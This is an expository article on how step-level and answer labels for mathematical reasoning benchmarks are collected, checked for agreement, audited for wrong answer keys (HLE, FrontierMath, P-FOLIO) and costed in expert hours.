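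The team chose solutions that ended in the wrong answer but scored highly with the current process reward model, because the model learns little from obvious mistakes. The team called these convincing wrong-answer solutions, and the reward model must have scored at least one step in each too highly. Collection ran in ten rounds, and after each round the team retrained the reward model on the new labels and used it to choose the next batch. In a smaller simulation, with a large reward model in place of the human annotators, this method needed about 2.6 times less data than random selection.

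PRM800K is a collection of mistakes that fooled a particular reward model. As a result, only 13% of the solutions from its main phase end in a correct answer, although 74% of the labelled steps are correct. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how often the model that wrote the solutions made mistakes, or which kinds were most common.

Candidates first labelled 30 solutions in which the researchers had already marked the steps that a reasonable person could call incorrect, and the team admitted only those who matched the researchers at least 75% of the time. It then slipped 10 to 20 similar problems into each round, removed annotators whose work declined, and turned common mistakes into teaching material. A 75% threshold still allows many errors in individual labels, which may be tolerable in training data, but a test set needs more checking.

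### Settling disagreements by vote

ProcessBench is a test set of 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. They collected several opinions on each solution. Each label gives the position of the first error or records that there is none.

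The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and had passed an examination and a tutorial, but they were slower and less accurate on olympiad problems when they weren't sure of the right approach. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions, but told them to still check the model's steps. Lightman and colleagues instead showed their annotators only the final answer, because they feared a reference solution would bias them towards one route. Their problems were easier, so their annotators had less need for reference solutions.

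Three experts labelled each solution independently. If they did not all agree, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, and kept the solution once three had given the same label. It discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. It also discarded the few (under 1%) where the experts found no error but the final answer was wrong.

| Source of the problems | First three annotators agreed, solution has an error | First three annotators agreed, solution has no error | Right final answer but a wrong step |
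|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The agreement figures cover only the solutions that were kept. Across all four sources, the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of those. Almost none of the discarded solutions had three matching labels, so the rate over everything the annotators read was nearer 46%. Discarding solutions also makes the benchmark easier than the models' real output, since it removes the errors that experts found hardest to locate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the set and that some of the remaining labels are probably wrong.

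The last column is the strongest evidence in ProcessBench for process evaluation. More than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer contained a mistake that three experts agreed on. The models date from 2024, so current models would probably have lower rates on the same problems.

### Whether a solution is wrong, and where

The table also shows that annotators agree far more often on a sound solution than on a flawed one. This is partly because there is only one way to mark a solution as having no error, while a flawed solution with nine steps has nine places where the first error could be marked. The ProcessBench figures don't isolate this effect, because annotators who disagree on a flawed solution may have chosen different steps, or one of them may have seen no error. Yeadon and colleagues had physics annotators judge separately whether a trace had an error and where it was.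 Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

Raw percentages like these can mislead, since two annotators will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 steps, each marks about 82 of them correct, and they agree on 90. If each had assigned labels at random at the same rates, both would have marked about 67 steps correct (0.82 × 0.82) and about 3 incorrect (0.18 × 0.18), so they would have agreed on about 70% by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67, which means that the annotators achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

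The kappa for the same 90% agreement depends on how often each annotator calls a step correct. If each had called half the steps correct, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. If each had called 95 of the 100 correct, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa would fall just below zero. Most steps in most solutions are correct, so chance can account for much of a high raw agreement on step labels.

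Annotators are unlikely to agree on the location of an error by chance, because a solution has many steps. If chance agreement were 15% for location and 50% for the existence of an error, the physics annotators' kappas would be about 0.33 and 0.72. Correcting for chance narrows the gap between agreement on location and agreement on existence only slightly.

The rest comes from ambiguity about where a mistake begins. In the x² + x = 0 solution, one annotator might mark the division by x, because that step loses the case x = 0, and another might mark the answer, because nothing before it is false. They agree that the solution fails and why, but their first-error labels differ. A rule about missing cases will make their labels match and raise kappa, but the higher kappa doesn't show that the rule puts the error in the right place. Annotators who share a faulty reference solution can also agree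 perfectly on a wrong label.

### Labelling proofs by frontier models

Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, applies strict rules to harder problems. The team took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and its shortlists, and asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for one stepwise solution to each. After removing malformed solutions and those that packed everything into a few dense steps, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% are to open-ended problems, which typically ask for a proof, so a judge can't assess them just by knowing the answer.

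The researchers began with a pilot in which they labelled three solutions themselves, went through them with the annotators, and revised the instructions. For each solution, one annotator then labelled every step, and three rounds of review followed. The work took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solutions as examples of a valid approach, and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

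Unlike a voter in ProcessBench, a reviewer starts from an existing label and a written reason. This helps with a long proof, because checking an objection is easier than finding one. But a reviewer may accept an objection they would not have raised, so three approvals in sequence are weaker evidence than three matching labels from people working alone.

The annotators marked 58% of the steps as correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

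Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 judges against these labels. In the table, balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on incorrect ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | Balanced F1, every step | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
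| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Weak judges fail by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B accepted almost every correct step and nine in ten of the incorrect ones. A simple average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps would be 54%, which would hide this failure. The same model had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 at finding the first error in Hard2Verify, even though its pass mark had been tuned on 100 Hard2Verify solutions. Harder problems and solutions from stronger models probably explain much of the fall, but Hard2Verify also uses a different standard, under which an unsupported step counts as wrong.

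One proof shows the kind of mistake that model judges can miss. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but had established it at only one point. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open judge, approved it without mentioning the gap.

Model judges, like people, had more trouble locating an error in a proof than deciding whether the proof was correct. GPT-5 scored 89.5 on whether a whole solution was correct and 69.7 on locating the first error. Its location score rose to 75.7 when the researchers asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step marked incorrect as the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from the same change, but Seed-OSS-36B lost almost twelve. Checking every step seems to help a judge that can already recognise errors.

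### Fatal and recoverable errors

A first-error label treats a sign slip the same as a flaw that breaks the argument. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdvancedMathBench* that this suits long proofs poorly, because a trivial slip often comes before the flaw that matters. Their annotators, who have doctoral-level training, record the first fatal error, every recoverable error before it, and a written explanation. A recoverable error is a local fault that a minor correction would fix, such as a notation slip or a small omitted justification. A fatal error, such as proving only one direction of an "if and only if" statement, breaks the argument.

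In one example, a model tries to prove that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any smooth closed curve with a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. Step 9 takes the circle to be the minimum because it is the only candidate the calculus produces. This error is fatal because the proof never shows that a minimum exists. A first-error rule would mark step 5 and miss the reason the proof fails. It would also count an annotator who noticed the sign error and one who went straight to step 9 as disagreeing.

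The distinction requires another judgement, since two experts can differ on whether a gap is small. Annotators flag doubtful cases for discussion. They also see models' assessments while they work, and although they are told not to trust these, the assessments could still influence the labels.

Kong and colleagues labelled 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics this way and used them to test newer judges. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 79% of the valid proofs and caught 73% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% and caught 38%, the same leniency that Pandit and colleagues had found a year earlier. A second score gave full credit only if the judge's reasons also matched the experts' notes. On that score, GPT-5.5's result on invalid proofs fell to 55%, because it had rejected some of them for the wrong reasons.

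GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness about conventional omissions or harmless notation. Their own scoring is similarly strict because it counts a proof as correct only if the experts recorded no error of either kind, so a judge gets no credit for passing a proof with a single recoverable error.

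## Checking whether the references are right

Teams check their references before release, as Cobbe and colleagues did when they had workers solve every GSM8K problem a second time, but some errors still get through. Audits search systematically for those errors after release. Like the original team, auditors need someone who can work out the right answer, and on the hardest benchmarks few people can. Alibaba recruited specialists to recheck Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI used models to flag suspect problems in FrontierMath before people reviewed them. Ansari and Liza translated the proofs in P-FOLIO into formal logic and tested them with a solver.

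### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI gathered them from specialists around the world, who supplied an answer and a rationale with each question. The organisers tested the submissions on leading models and sent the questions that the models mostly got wrong to human reviewers.

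This filter made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong reference answers. If a specialist submits an easy question with a wrong answer, the models will solve it, but their answers will not match the stored one, so the question will look hard enough to keep.

In July 2025 Andrew White of FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, cite this among the complaints that led them to audit the whole exam. They work for Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen language-model team, and they scored Qwen models, among others, before and after the repair.

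In the first stage, outside reviewers judged each item's problem, answer and rationale separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the auditors compared the results with the stored answer. In-house experts then weighed the reviews and the model results. They could send an item back for another review if strong models kept failing it, but they did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was right. They passed only the 668 items for which they had positive evidence that the problem and answer were sound.

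The second stage dealt with items that looked faulty but fixable. Two outside teams worked independently, correcting first the problem, then the solution, then the answer. In-house experts chose one team's version or combined the two, changing as little as possible so that the question still tested what its writer had intended. This produced 1,143 repaired items. The auditors labelled the remaining 689 uncertain and recorded the reason for each, along with the kind of specialist who could settle it.

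Many of the 689 may be sound, so the original set may contain more than 668 good items. The auditors attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle what is correct. In engineering and the humanities, they marked about three quarters of the flagged rationales as uncertain and almost none as invalid.

The next table covers the 1,832 items that did not pass the first stage.

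| Subject | Problem valid | Answer valid | Rationale invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | over 92% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| Biology and medicine | over 92% | 58.6% | 66.4% |
| Chemistry | 73.3% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Physics | 30.0% | under 30% | 10.9% (67.0% uncertain) |

The rationales were the weakest part. Nearly all the flagged mathematics items had a well-posed problem and most had a correct answer, but about two thirds had an invalid rationale. The share of invalid rationales across all of HLE's mathematics items is probably lower, since the table leaves out the items that passed.

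The 668 passing items are not certified reference chains, however. HLE scores depend only on the final answer, so a faulty rationale alone did not disqualify an item. A team that wanted to use HLE for process evaluation would have to check those rationales again.

"Invalid" also covers more than bad reasoning. Among the repaired items, notation errors such as broken formulas or wrong symbols made up 63.3% of the rationale faults in computer science and 40.0% in chemistry. In mathematics, the most common fault made up 40.1%, but it is unclear what this fault is. Zhai and colleagues call it missing information in their results, but in their list of definitions they describe the same category as steps that contradict established facts.

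One of the auditors' repairs concerns speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger target model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what fraction of proposals the target accepts if the same model plays both roles. The stored answer was "less than 1", because the two roles use different routines on the graphics chip and the results differ slightly. The auditors changed it to exactly 1. In theory, the target accepts a proposal with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the target and draft models give it. If the models are identical, p = q and the result is 1.

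The correction is right in theory, but the question's writer may have meant to ask about real hardware. If so, the auditors changed what the question tests.

Another repair had a firmer basis. The stored answer to a geometry problem was a general formula in n, and the auditors showed that it was wrong by working out the cases for small n by hand. The correct formula was n(n + 1)/2. Trying small cases is an easy way to check any formula, and it takes less expertise than following the derivation.

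### How the repairs changed HLE scores

Zhai and colleagues ran the models five times per question on the text-only part of the exam, before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only the items whose problem or answer they changed.

| Model | All items, original | All items, repaired | Changed items, original | Changed items, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
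| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 7 to 10 points. The models stayed in the same order, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking were no longer tied. Qwen's gain of 8.2 points is the third smallest of the seven, so there is no sign in the table that the auditors favoured their own model.

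The table also shows roughly how many corrections affected the scores. Grok 4.1 Fast gained about 35 points on the changed items and 9 points overall, so those items must be about a quarter of the exam. The other models' gains imply a similar share. But Zhai and colleagues repaired 46% of all items, so many of their repairs changed only the rationale. Those repairs could not affect the scores, because the standard scoring program does not read rationales.

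The weaker models did much better on the changed items than on the rest. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 43% of the changed items and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% of the others. Gemini 3 Pro did nearly equally well on both.

One explanation is how HLE was collected. Sound questions got in because they were hard, but some faulty ones got in because their stored answers were wrong, so the faulty ones would be easier than the sound ones once corrected. Another explanation is that the auditors saw models' proposals while repairing items, so the corrected answers may lean towards what models tend to say. New specialists could test this by solving a sample of the changed items without seeing the models' answers.

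### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, originally had 350 problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Tiers 1 to 3 held 300 of them, and Tier 4 held the 50 hardest. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, so scoring is automatic and ignores the reasoning.

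Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems. Keeping the rest private stops models from memorising them, but it also prevents outside mathematicians from finding mistakes, as White did in HLE. OpenAI paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it first commissioned and can see the solutions to all but 50, which are held back for independent testing. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

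Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate were far too low. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an analysis from before the audit, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. With up to 70% of the problems within reach and 10% faulty, it estimated that about 20% were too hard for the models of the time.

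Some errors were found one at a time, such as the three that the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records in January 2026. In one Tier 4 problem, the grading program was wrong. Epoch AI regraded the answers it already had, and five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 got credit. In another, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI corrected it and reran only the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, two of which solved the new version. The tier has 48 private problems, so each one counts for about two percentage points.

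The third error was in a public example problem. Its writer had misstated the question, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

Epoch AI then ran a systematic audit. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on the page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June:

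| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final share of problems with errors is higher than the third that the models had flagged. Epoch AI's announcements give only the totals, so they don't show whether the human reviewers found errors that the models had missed or the models flagged more problems later. Tier 4 did not have a higher share of errors than the easier tiers, but Epoch AI removed 14% of Tier 4 problems, compared with under 2% of the others. Perhaps research-level problems are harder to fix once somebody finds an error.

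Epoch AI has not sorted the errors into kinds as Zhai and colleagues did. The earlier cases involved the answer key, the grading program or the wording of the problem. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes the errors in the audit as "small but critical". In a problem with one numerical answer, a missing condition or a slip in the last line of the solution can make the reference useless, even if most of the mathematics is sound.

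The newsletter also reports that all scores rose and that the models' ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, came first with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. If every error had made the stored answer wrong, even a perfect solver could not have scored above 58% on the original benchmark, and readers would have concluded that it could not solve about four in ten of the problems.

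### P-FOLIO

The P-FOLIO annotators cited the premises behind each step of their logic proofs, so Ansari and Liza could test the steps without a mathematician to judge them. They used a language model, o3-mini, to translate each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about individuals and about "all" or "some" of a group. They then tested the translated steps with Z3, a logic solver.

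One problem has two premises:

1. Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician.
2. Schmidt sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag.

The annotator had to prove that some German politician was a member of both bodies, and did so in one step, citing only premise 2.

The solver tests the step by searching for a case where premise 2 is true and the conclusion is false. It can find one in which Schmidt was a Danish farmer who sat in both bodies and no German politician did. Premise 2 doesn't rule this out, so the step fails.

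Ansari and Liza then repeated the test with every premise in the problem. Schmidt is a German politician by premise 1 and belongs to both bodies by premise 2, so the conclusion can no longer be false. The annotator's claim was correct, but the recorded support for it was incomplete.

The results for all the proofs they tested were:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| All steps in 386 proofs | 1,514 |
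| Steps with a usable translation | 1,371 |
| Steps the solver tested | 1,305 |
| Followed from the cited premises | 1,075 |
| Followed only from the full set of premises | 191 |
| Did not follow from the full set | 39 |

Only 202 of the 386 proofs (52.3%) passed completely. Proofs average about four steps, so a 17.6% failure rate per tested step is enough to make roughly half of them fail.

Ansari and Liza examined the last 39 steps by hand. They blamed 21 on the annotator's reasoning, 11 on o3-mini's translation, and 7 on faults in the formal versions of the premises. The 21 reasoning errors are 1.6% of the steps tested.

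In one of the 21, a premise is that the song "As It Was" is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it is neither, but the premise leaves open that one of the two is true. The annotator probably missed the slip because everyone knows that a Harry Styles song is not from the 12th century, so the conclusion is true even though it doesn't follow from the premise.

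Whether the 1.6% or the 17.6% matters more depends on how the proofs are used. A judge that needs only true intermediate statements would rarely make errors because of them, but a program that compares a model's cited premises with the annotator's would do so much more often. In the Schmidt problem, it would mark down a model for correctly citing both premises. Ansari and Liza did not rescore any models, so nobody yet knows how much such mismatches have changed P-FOLIO results.

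Errors in translation limit what the audit can show. In one problem, Wildfeed is the name of a television programme. The dataset's formula treats "being Wildfeed" as a property, while o3-mini's treats Wildfeed as an individual. The solver could not match the two formulas, so it rejected a valid step.

A step can also pass wrongly because of a bad translation. Ansari and Liza read 50 of the 1,075 passing steps and judged 46 of the translations faithful. Three were stronger than the original sentence, which is harmless for that step because if the stronger claim follows, so does the weaker one. The fourth changed the meaning, so that step may have passed wrongly. They did not do the same check on the 191 steps with incomplete support, some of which may also be translation errors.

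Filtering also limits the result. Ansari and Liza started with 871 problems that had a written proof and discarded more than half before testing any step. They dropped 3 because the correct label was "uncertain", 105 because the solver could not read the formulas, 354 because the formal premises did not support the label in the dataset, and 23 because they would have worked only after someone moved a bracket. The remaining 386 problems have the cleanest formulas. If careful formulas tend to go with careful proofs, an audit of all 871 would find more errors.

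### Errors that pass from one benchmark to the next

P-FOLIO inherited the faults in the 354 problems from FOLIO, the earlier dataset that supplied its problems and formulas. Ansari and Liza matched 208 of the 354 to a recognisable pattern. In 75, the conclusion uses a property that none of the premises mentions, and in 45, the name for the same thing is spelled two different ways. They left the other 146 unexplained.

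A mismatch between an English premise and its formula can make a sound proof look wrong. In one problem, the English premise describes Bob as a businessman, but the FOLIO formula records only that he is a business person. An annotator repeated the premise by writing "Bob is a businessman", and the solver rejected the step. The fault would not be visible to a model that works from the English text, but anyone who checks its proof with a solver would count the same correct step as an error.

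Step labels can also inherit errors, since the ProcessBench annotators relied on existing reference solutions for help with hard problems. Anyone who builds on a benchmark should therefore record which version they used, so that when its owners correct a problem, people can tell which later datasets still contain the old answer.

### How to audit a reference set

The three audits suggest a workable procedure.

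1. Decide what counts as valid for the problem, the answer and each step of the solution, and record the verdicts separately. A single verdict per item would have hidden HLE's pattern of good problems with bad rationales.
2. Draw a random sample before looking at any model's results, and use it to estimate the error rate. If specialists find 10 faulty items in a random 200, the rate is about 5%, with a plausible range of 3% to 9%. Epoch AI's count of known errors could not give such an estimate, because it included only the errors that somebody had happened to notice.
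3. Ask a specialist to solve each sampled problem before reading the reference. A reviewer who starts from the reference tends to accept its assumptions, including the ones its writer forgot to state.
4. Use cheaper signals to search the remaining items. Useful ones include several models agreeing on an answer that differs from the key, a solver rejecting a step, and a formula failing on small cases. Low model confidence may also help. Zhai and colleagues found that models' stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on average after the repair of a faulty problem statement.
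5. Find out where each fault lies before counting it. A failed check can come from the problem, the answer, a step, its citations or the checking tool, and Ansari and Liza would have blamed annotators for 230 bad steps if they had stopped at the first test.
6. Have two people repair each faulty item independently, and ask a third to compare the results. Set aside the items that nobody can settle and report how many there are.
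7. Publish the corrections under a new version number and rerun every model. Epoch AI's January shortcut of rerunning only the stronger models was reasonable for a single problem, but it gave the weaker models no chance to gain the point.

A random sample measures how common errors are, while a targeted search finds as many of them as the budget allows. Auditors who do only the search can repair many items but can't tell how many faulty ones are left.

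### The bias from rechecking only what models get wrong

Errors in the key are easiest to find among the questions on which a model disagrees with it, but rechecking only those questions biases the corrected scores upwards.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 100 of them. A model matches the key on 600 questions and differs on 400. Auditors check only those 400 and find 80 errors in the key. The model had the correct answer on 60 of these, so its score rises from 600 to 660.

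The other 20 wrong keys are among the 600 matches, where the model made the same mistake as the question writer. The auditors never look at them, so the model keeps 20 points it should not have. Its true score is 640. The auditors report an error rate of 8% when the real one is 10%.

Comparisons between models are distorted more. A second model that answers those 20 questions correctly gets no credit for them, so it loses two percentage points while the first model gains two. The audit has moved the two models' scores four points apart only because the auditors used the first model to choose what to check.

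Models and question writers sometimes make the same mistakes. *SuperGPQA* found that leading models repeated wrong answers from exercise websites that some of its experts had consulted. A model that has memorised a benchmark's wrong answers would also agree with the key, so an audit that checks only disagreements would miss those errors.

According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found wrong keys in 63 of 69 disputed cases. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. This is good evidence that a key is probably wrong when strong models agree on a different answer. But the 63 wrong keys, 1.2% of the questions, give only a minimum for the error rate,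 because errors were most likely to show up in the disputed cases.

HLE's auditors avoided the worst of this bias because their reviewers looked at every item, regardless of how models had answered it. Epoch AI hasn't published enough about its AI-assisted review to tell how much it relied on models disagreeing with the answer key.

The remedy is to check some of the agreements too. In the example, auditors who reviewed a random 150 of the 600 matching questions would expect to find about five wrong keys. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of 20 wrong keys among all 600, which they can subtract from the model's score. Reviewers should also see the two candidate answers without knowing which one is the key, since someone who knows that a strong model disputed the key may side with the model too readily.

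## Counting the cost in hours and money

Writing, labelling and auditing references all take paid time from people who understand the problems. A team can estimate the bill before it hires anyone:

cost = (items kept + items discarded) × (writing + review + adjudication hours) × hourly pay

An item is whatever the experts work on, such as a problem with its solution or a model's proof with its step labels. For proofs, labelling time replaces writing time. The formula includes discarded items because experts have usually worked on them before anyone drops them.

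### Filling in the hours

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues report that a proof took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. That is 2.55 hours per proof, or 510 hours for all 200, which fits their stated total of more than 500. The 63 minutes must therefore cover all three rounds of review, since 63 minutes per round would bring the total to about 930 hours. At $90 an hour, a typical advertised rate for mathematicians in late 2026, the work would cost about $46,000, or $230 per proof and $25 per step. This leaves out the researchers' own time and the fee of the company that supplied the annotators.

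Pandit and colleagues spent almost nothing on discards, because they removed the 40 unsuitable solutions before any annotator saw them. The ProcessBench team learned which solutions to drop only after five experts had failed to agree on them. It discarded about 30% of its solutions and kept the other 3,400, so it must have discarded nearly 1,500. Each of those had used five labels, while most of the kept solutions needed only three. By this arithmetic, the discarded solutions took almost two fifths of the experts' labels. The formula, which assumes the same hours for every item, would give a share of 30%.

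Strict selection also raises the cost of written questions. GPQA's specialists wrote and validated 546 questions, but only 448 are in the main set and 198 in the Diamond subset, so each Diamond question costs as much as writing and validating about 2.8 questions.

### What experts earn

*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, tracks the hourly rates that data companies advertise. On 4 December 2026, the median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90, with company medians ranging from $37 at Invisible to $114 at AfterQuery. The gap was much wider in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised a median of $300 and Volga Partners $24. Roles in the same category can differ a lot in difficulty, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean lower pay for the same work.

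Press reports give similar rates for the middle of the market and much higher ones at the top. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, told Fast Company Middle East in late 2025 that it paid more than $85 an hour on average. According to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from the same period, Mercor's contract roles paid $20 to $185 an hour, and Surge AI offered up to $1,000 for startup chief executives and venture capital partners. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, reports $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

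The next table shows what 510 hours, the labour in Hard2Verify, would cost at some of these rates.

| Advertised rate | Kind of work | Cost of 510 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $37 | Mathematics and science, lowest company median | $18,900 |
| $90 | Mathematics and science, median | $45,900 |
| $114 | Mathematics and science, highest company median | $58,100 |
| $170 | Condensed matter physics | $86,700 |
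| $400 | Civil rights law | $204,000 |

Benchmark builders don't always pay by the hour. Humanity's Last Exam offered a $500,000 prize pool. Scale Labs lists $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, with optional co-authorship for anyone whose question entered the final set. Averaged over 2,500 questions, the pool comes to $200 per question, enough for a little over two hours at $90 an hour. But at least 1,950 questions earned no money. One contributor reports on a personal page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, receiving $500 in total for 14 accepted questions, about $36 each.

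Prizes fix the organisers' spending in advance, and academics value co-authorship of a well-known paper, which a company building a private test set can't offer. The prize pool paid only for the questions. Alibaba's auditors later repaired 1,143 of them, with two outside teams working separately and an in-house expert choosing between the results. If each team spent two hours on an item and the in-house expert spent one, the repairs would have cost about $514,000 at $90 an hour, slightly more than the original prizes.

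There is less evidence on pay for FrontierMath. In job postings that appear to relate to it, Epoch AI offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, plus a base of $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. At those rates, 350 problems would cost between $105,000 and $350,000 to write, before any base pay or review. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and inventing one presumably takes longer, so $300 a problem may be poor pay compared with the rate card.

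### Why step labels cost more than answers

Suppose a team has 1,000 problems and wants to assess four models' solutions to each, with ten steps per solution. Labeling every step takes 1,000 × 4 × 10 = 40,000 labels. Marking the final answers takes only 1,000 reference answers, because a program can compare each one with any number of solutions. If the team adds a fifth model, it needs another 10,000 step labels but no new reference answers.

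Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a model to score unfinished solutions without human annotators. They sampled many solutions to each question and labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct. They add that a correct step is not always useful, and that asking people to judge usefulness as well as correctness would take even more labour.

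Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that step labels cost several times as much as outcome labels, noting that solutions in two test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps. That estimate is reasonable if a person has to judge each outcome. But once a reference answer exists, an extra outcome label costs nothing, so the cost ratio grows with the number of solutions. It is 40 to 1 in the example above and 50 to 1 after the fifth model.

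At Hard2Verify's pace of about 16 minutes per step, 40,000 labels would take around 11,000 hours and cost about $1 million. The reference answers might take two hours each to write and re-solve and cost $180,000 in all, but the team would probably need them anyway to help its annotators. Easier problems are far cheaper to label. At the same pace, PRM800K's 800,000 labels would have taken about 220,000 hours and cost nearly $20 million, so its annotators must have worked much faster on school competition problems. They could also stop at the first error.

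Long solutions also cost more because each step may depend on any earlier step. A ten-step solution has 45 possible links between steps, and a twenty-step solution has 190. Doubling the length doubles the number of labels but roughly quadruples the possible links an annotator may have to consider. Few of these are real links, and if a solution cites its premises, the annotator can see which links to check.

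### What a small set costs in precision

High costs push teams towards small sets, and small sets give imprecise scores. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the 95% interval around its score is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the items are a random sample of the problems the team cares about, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% is ±7 points with 200 items and ±2 with 2,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many items. At Hard2Verify's cost per proof, going from 200 to 2,000 proofs would raise the total from $46,000 to about $460,000.

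The number of labels can overstate how precisely a set measures a judge. Hard2Verify's 1,860 step labels come from 200 solutions to 80 problems, and a judge that misunderstands a problem will probably misjudge many of its steps. If a judge always got either all or none of a problem's labels right, the set would be only as precise as 80 independent items, with an interval of ±11 points at a score of 50%. The true precision is somewhere between that of 80 and 1,860 independent items.

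Scores are even less precise when they cover only part of the set. Judging by the percentages Pandit and colleagues report, only 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout. GPT-5 accepted 85.7% of these and the older model o3 accepted 90.5%, a difference of only two solutions (36 against 38).

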